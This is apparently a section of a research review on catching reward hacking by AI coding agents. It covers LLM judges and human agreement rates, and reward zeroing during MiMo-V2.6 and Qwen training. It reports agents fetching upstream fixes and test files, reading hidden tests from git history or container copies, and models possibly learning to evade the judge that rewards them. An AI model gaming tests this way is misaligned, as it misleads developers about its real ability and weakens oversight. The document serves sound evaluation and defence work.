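A violation requires evidence that the agent used a specific shortcut, that it did so knowingly, and that the shortcut affected or was meant to affect the grade. In one run, the agent had to write tests for an existing project. It requested the "verbatim" source of the upstream test file from a public file host, and the expected values from that file then appeared in the agent's own tests. The request shows that the agent was seeking the upstream file, and the matching values show that it used it. If a pass looks wrong but the evidence is weaker, the judges label it unearned.

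### How far to trust the verdicts

Researchers usually check judges against people. Two members of Ludwig's team read 400 Qwen trajectories, covering 100 tasks in all four conditions. They agreed with the judges about whether the agent had attempted a shortcut in 87.8% of runs, and about whether one had helped in 82.3%. Agreement was highest with the default prompt and an open network, at 95% on attempts and 93% on whether a shortcut had helped. The two readers split the tasks between them, so the study doesn't show how often two people would agree.

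These averages don't show how much the readers and judges disagreed in the condition that matters most for the instruction. In the 100 runs with the instruction and an open network, the readers found attempts in 33 and the judges in 21. The readers thought a shortcut had helped in all 33 of those runs, while the judges thought so in only 10. The instruction reduced attempts from 91 to 33 in every 100 runs by the readers' count, and from 96 to 21 by the judges' count.

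Ludwig and colleagues don't explain the gap. They prioritized tasks whose labels differed between conditions, so the sample has a higher share of contested cases than the full set, and its error rate doesn't directly apply to the other tasks. Even so, the instruction probably has a large effect, but a smaller one than the main table suggests.

Luo and colleagues used only 39 trajectories for their check. Two of the researchers agreed on 34 of them, or 87.2%, about whether the pass was legitimate. High agreement can mean little if nearly all cases get the same label, so they also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

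κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The researchers' kappa was 0.25, which implies that two people labelling the runs at random, but using each label as often as the researchers did, would have agreed about 83% of the time, almost as often as the researchers. On the three-way label, the researchers agreed in 31 cases, with a kappa of 0.54, and the judges matched them in all 31. This result is weaker than it sounds because it leaves out the eight runs that people found hard to classify. Even for clear cases, 31 correct verdicts out of 31 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%.

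Luo and colleagues judged only the passing runs, which also makes models hard to compare. They found violations on 73% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in their comparison for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Most of these violations involved the git history, not the network.

A model that stops copying may fail tasks it used to pass, which removes them from the count, but this explains little of the fall. The rates were still 67% and 11% on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed. A difference in set-up could explain more, because Luo and colleagues used existing runs and did not make access to the network or the git history uniform. Given this data, they are right not to attribute the fall to better-behaved models.

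Judges also miss shortcuts they weren't designed to detect. Adams and colleagues limited their first judges to hacks they had already found, so that they could calibrate the judges properly. They therefore keep reading samples of runs, with help from language models, and record the agents' network requests to make this review easier.

When a judge finds a new route, the operator can block it and then use the judge to check the repair. Luo and colleagues blocked one route through the git history of a SWE-Bench Pro task and confirmed that the original command no longer worked. When they ran the task again with live agents, the agent in one of seven runs read the hidden test from another copy in the container image, a copy that replaying the original command could not have revealed.

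### Setting the reward to zero

In training, a judge's verdict can change what the model learns. Xiaomi used several measures together, beginning before reinforcement learning. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the team collected cases in which earlier versions of the model had hacked rewards, then used the model to rewrite them. In each rewritten case, the model recognises the mistake in its reasoning, revises that turn and continues from the task description. The team added these examples to mid-training, the stage between general pre-training and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the examples improved the model's behaviour but gives no figure.

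For reinforcement learning, the team added the closed network and the search for leaks described earlier, and an instruction not to retrieve existing solutions. Gui, however, cites a 2026 post by the evaluation company Vals.ai whose title claims that two thirds of MiMo-V2.6's coding tasks leak the answer. If the claim covers the environments that Xiaomi trained on, the search missed many leaks.

The last measure adjusts rewards. For most coding tasks, when some of the 16 attempts pass and others fail, a grading model examines all 16 together. It can read the repository and run its own tests. If it confirms that an attempt depended on an external or leaked answer, the training software sets that attempt's reward to zero before calculating the group average.

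Suppose that four of the 16 runs pass honestly, four pass by fetching the fix and eight fail. Without the correction, the average reward is 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5. If the grader catches all four fetched passes, the average falls to 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25. Subtracting the average from each run's reward gives these advantages:

| Runs | No correction | All four fetches caught | Two of four caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 honest passes | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.625 |
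| Fetched passes that the grader catches | – | −0.25 | −0.375 |
| Fetched passes that the grader misses | +0.5 | – | +0.625 |
| 8 failures | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.375 |

With the full correction, the update discourages fetching as much as failing and encourages honest passes more than before. If the software instead calculated the average first and then set the fetched runs' advantages to zero, the update would discourage honest failures but neither encourage nor discourage fetching, so an agent that could not solve the task would still do better to fetch.

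The last column shows what happens when the grader is less reliable. The two fetches that it misses get a larger advantage than they would have had with no correction at all, because the average has fallen. Over all four fetched runs, the mean advantage is still +0.125, so the update encourages fetching on balance. In general, if a group has *N* runs, of which *h* pass honestly and *k* pass by fetching, the update discourages fetching on average only if the grader catches a fraction

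*s* > 1 − *h* ÷ (*N* − *k*).

The right-hand side is the failure rate among the runs that didn't fetch. In the example it is two thirds, so the grader has to catch at least three of the four fetches. If only one of the 12 other runs had passed, the grader would have to catch more than 92%, and if none had passed, any fetch it missed would encourage fetching overall. A penalty is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where Gui found that agents search most. *MiMo-V2.6* then shifts some of the advantage towards better-written passing solutions, which changes the exact values but doesn't remove this problem.

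Xiaomi reports that the logged share of hacks confirmed by the grader stayed below 2% throughout training for both versions of the model. This figure leaves out fetches that the grader missed and attempts that the closed network blocked. It also does not show how much the penalty contributed, because the team did not measure the share without it and the other safeguards were in place at the same time.

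Gui's runs suggest that the habit persisted. The smaller version he tested, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, triggered flags on four of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, and on two of them it tried to reach the live upstream project. This is compatible with the 2% figure, because the penalty covers only runs that depended on a leaked answer. An agent that tries a download, fails and then repairs the bug itself keeps its full reward, so the training update reinforces the download attempt along with the honest work. A developer would have to penalise the attempts directly to discourage them, which is fair only if the prompt forbids them.

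In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team reports a larger measured effect from a similar approach. The team monitored trajectories and used a judge to remove badly specified tasks from training. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the model passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the ordinary score alone would have made the model look worse. The team introduced the monitoring and the judge together, and the better tasks may account for much of the rise in clean passes.

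The Qwen Team also warns that a model in training can learn to exploit the judge that rewards it. The rate of detected hacks may therefore fall because the model has found ways of copying the published fix that this judge does not detect. Developers can test for this by having people, or a judge not used in training, read a sample of the finished model's runs.
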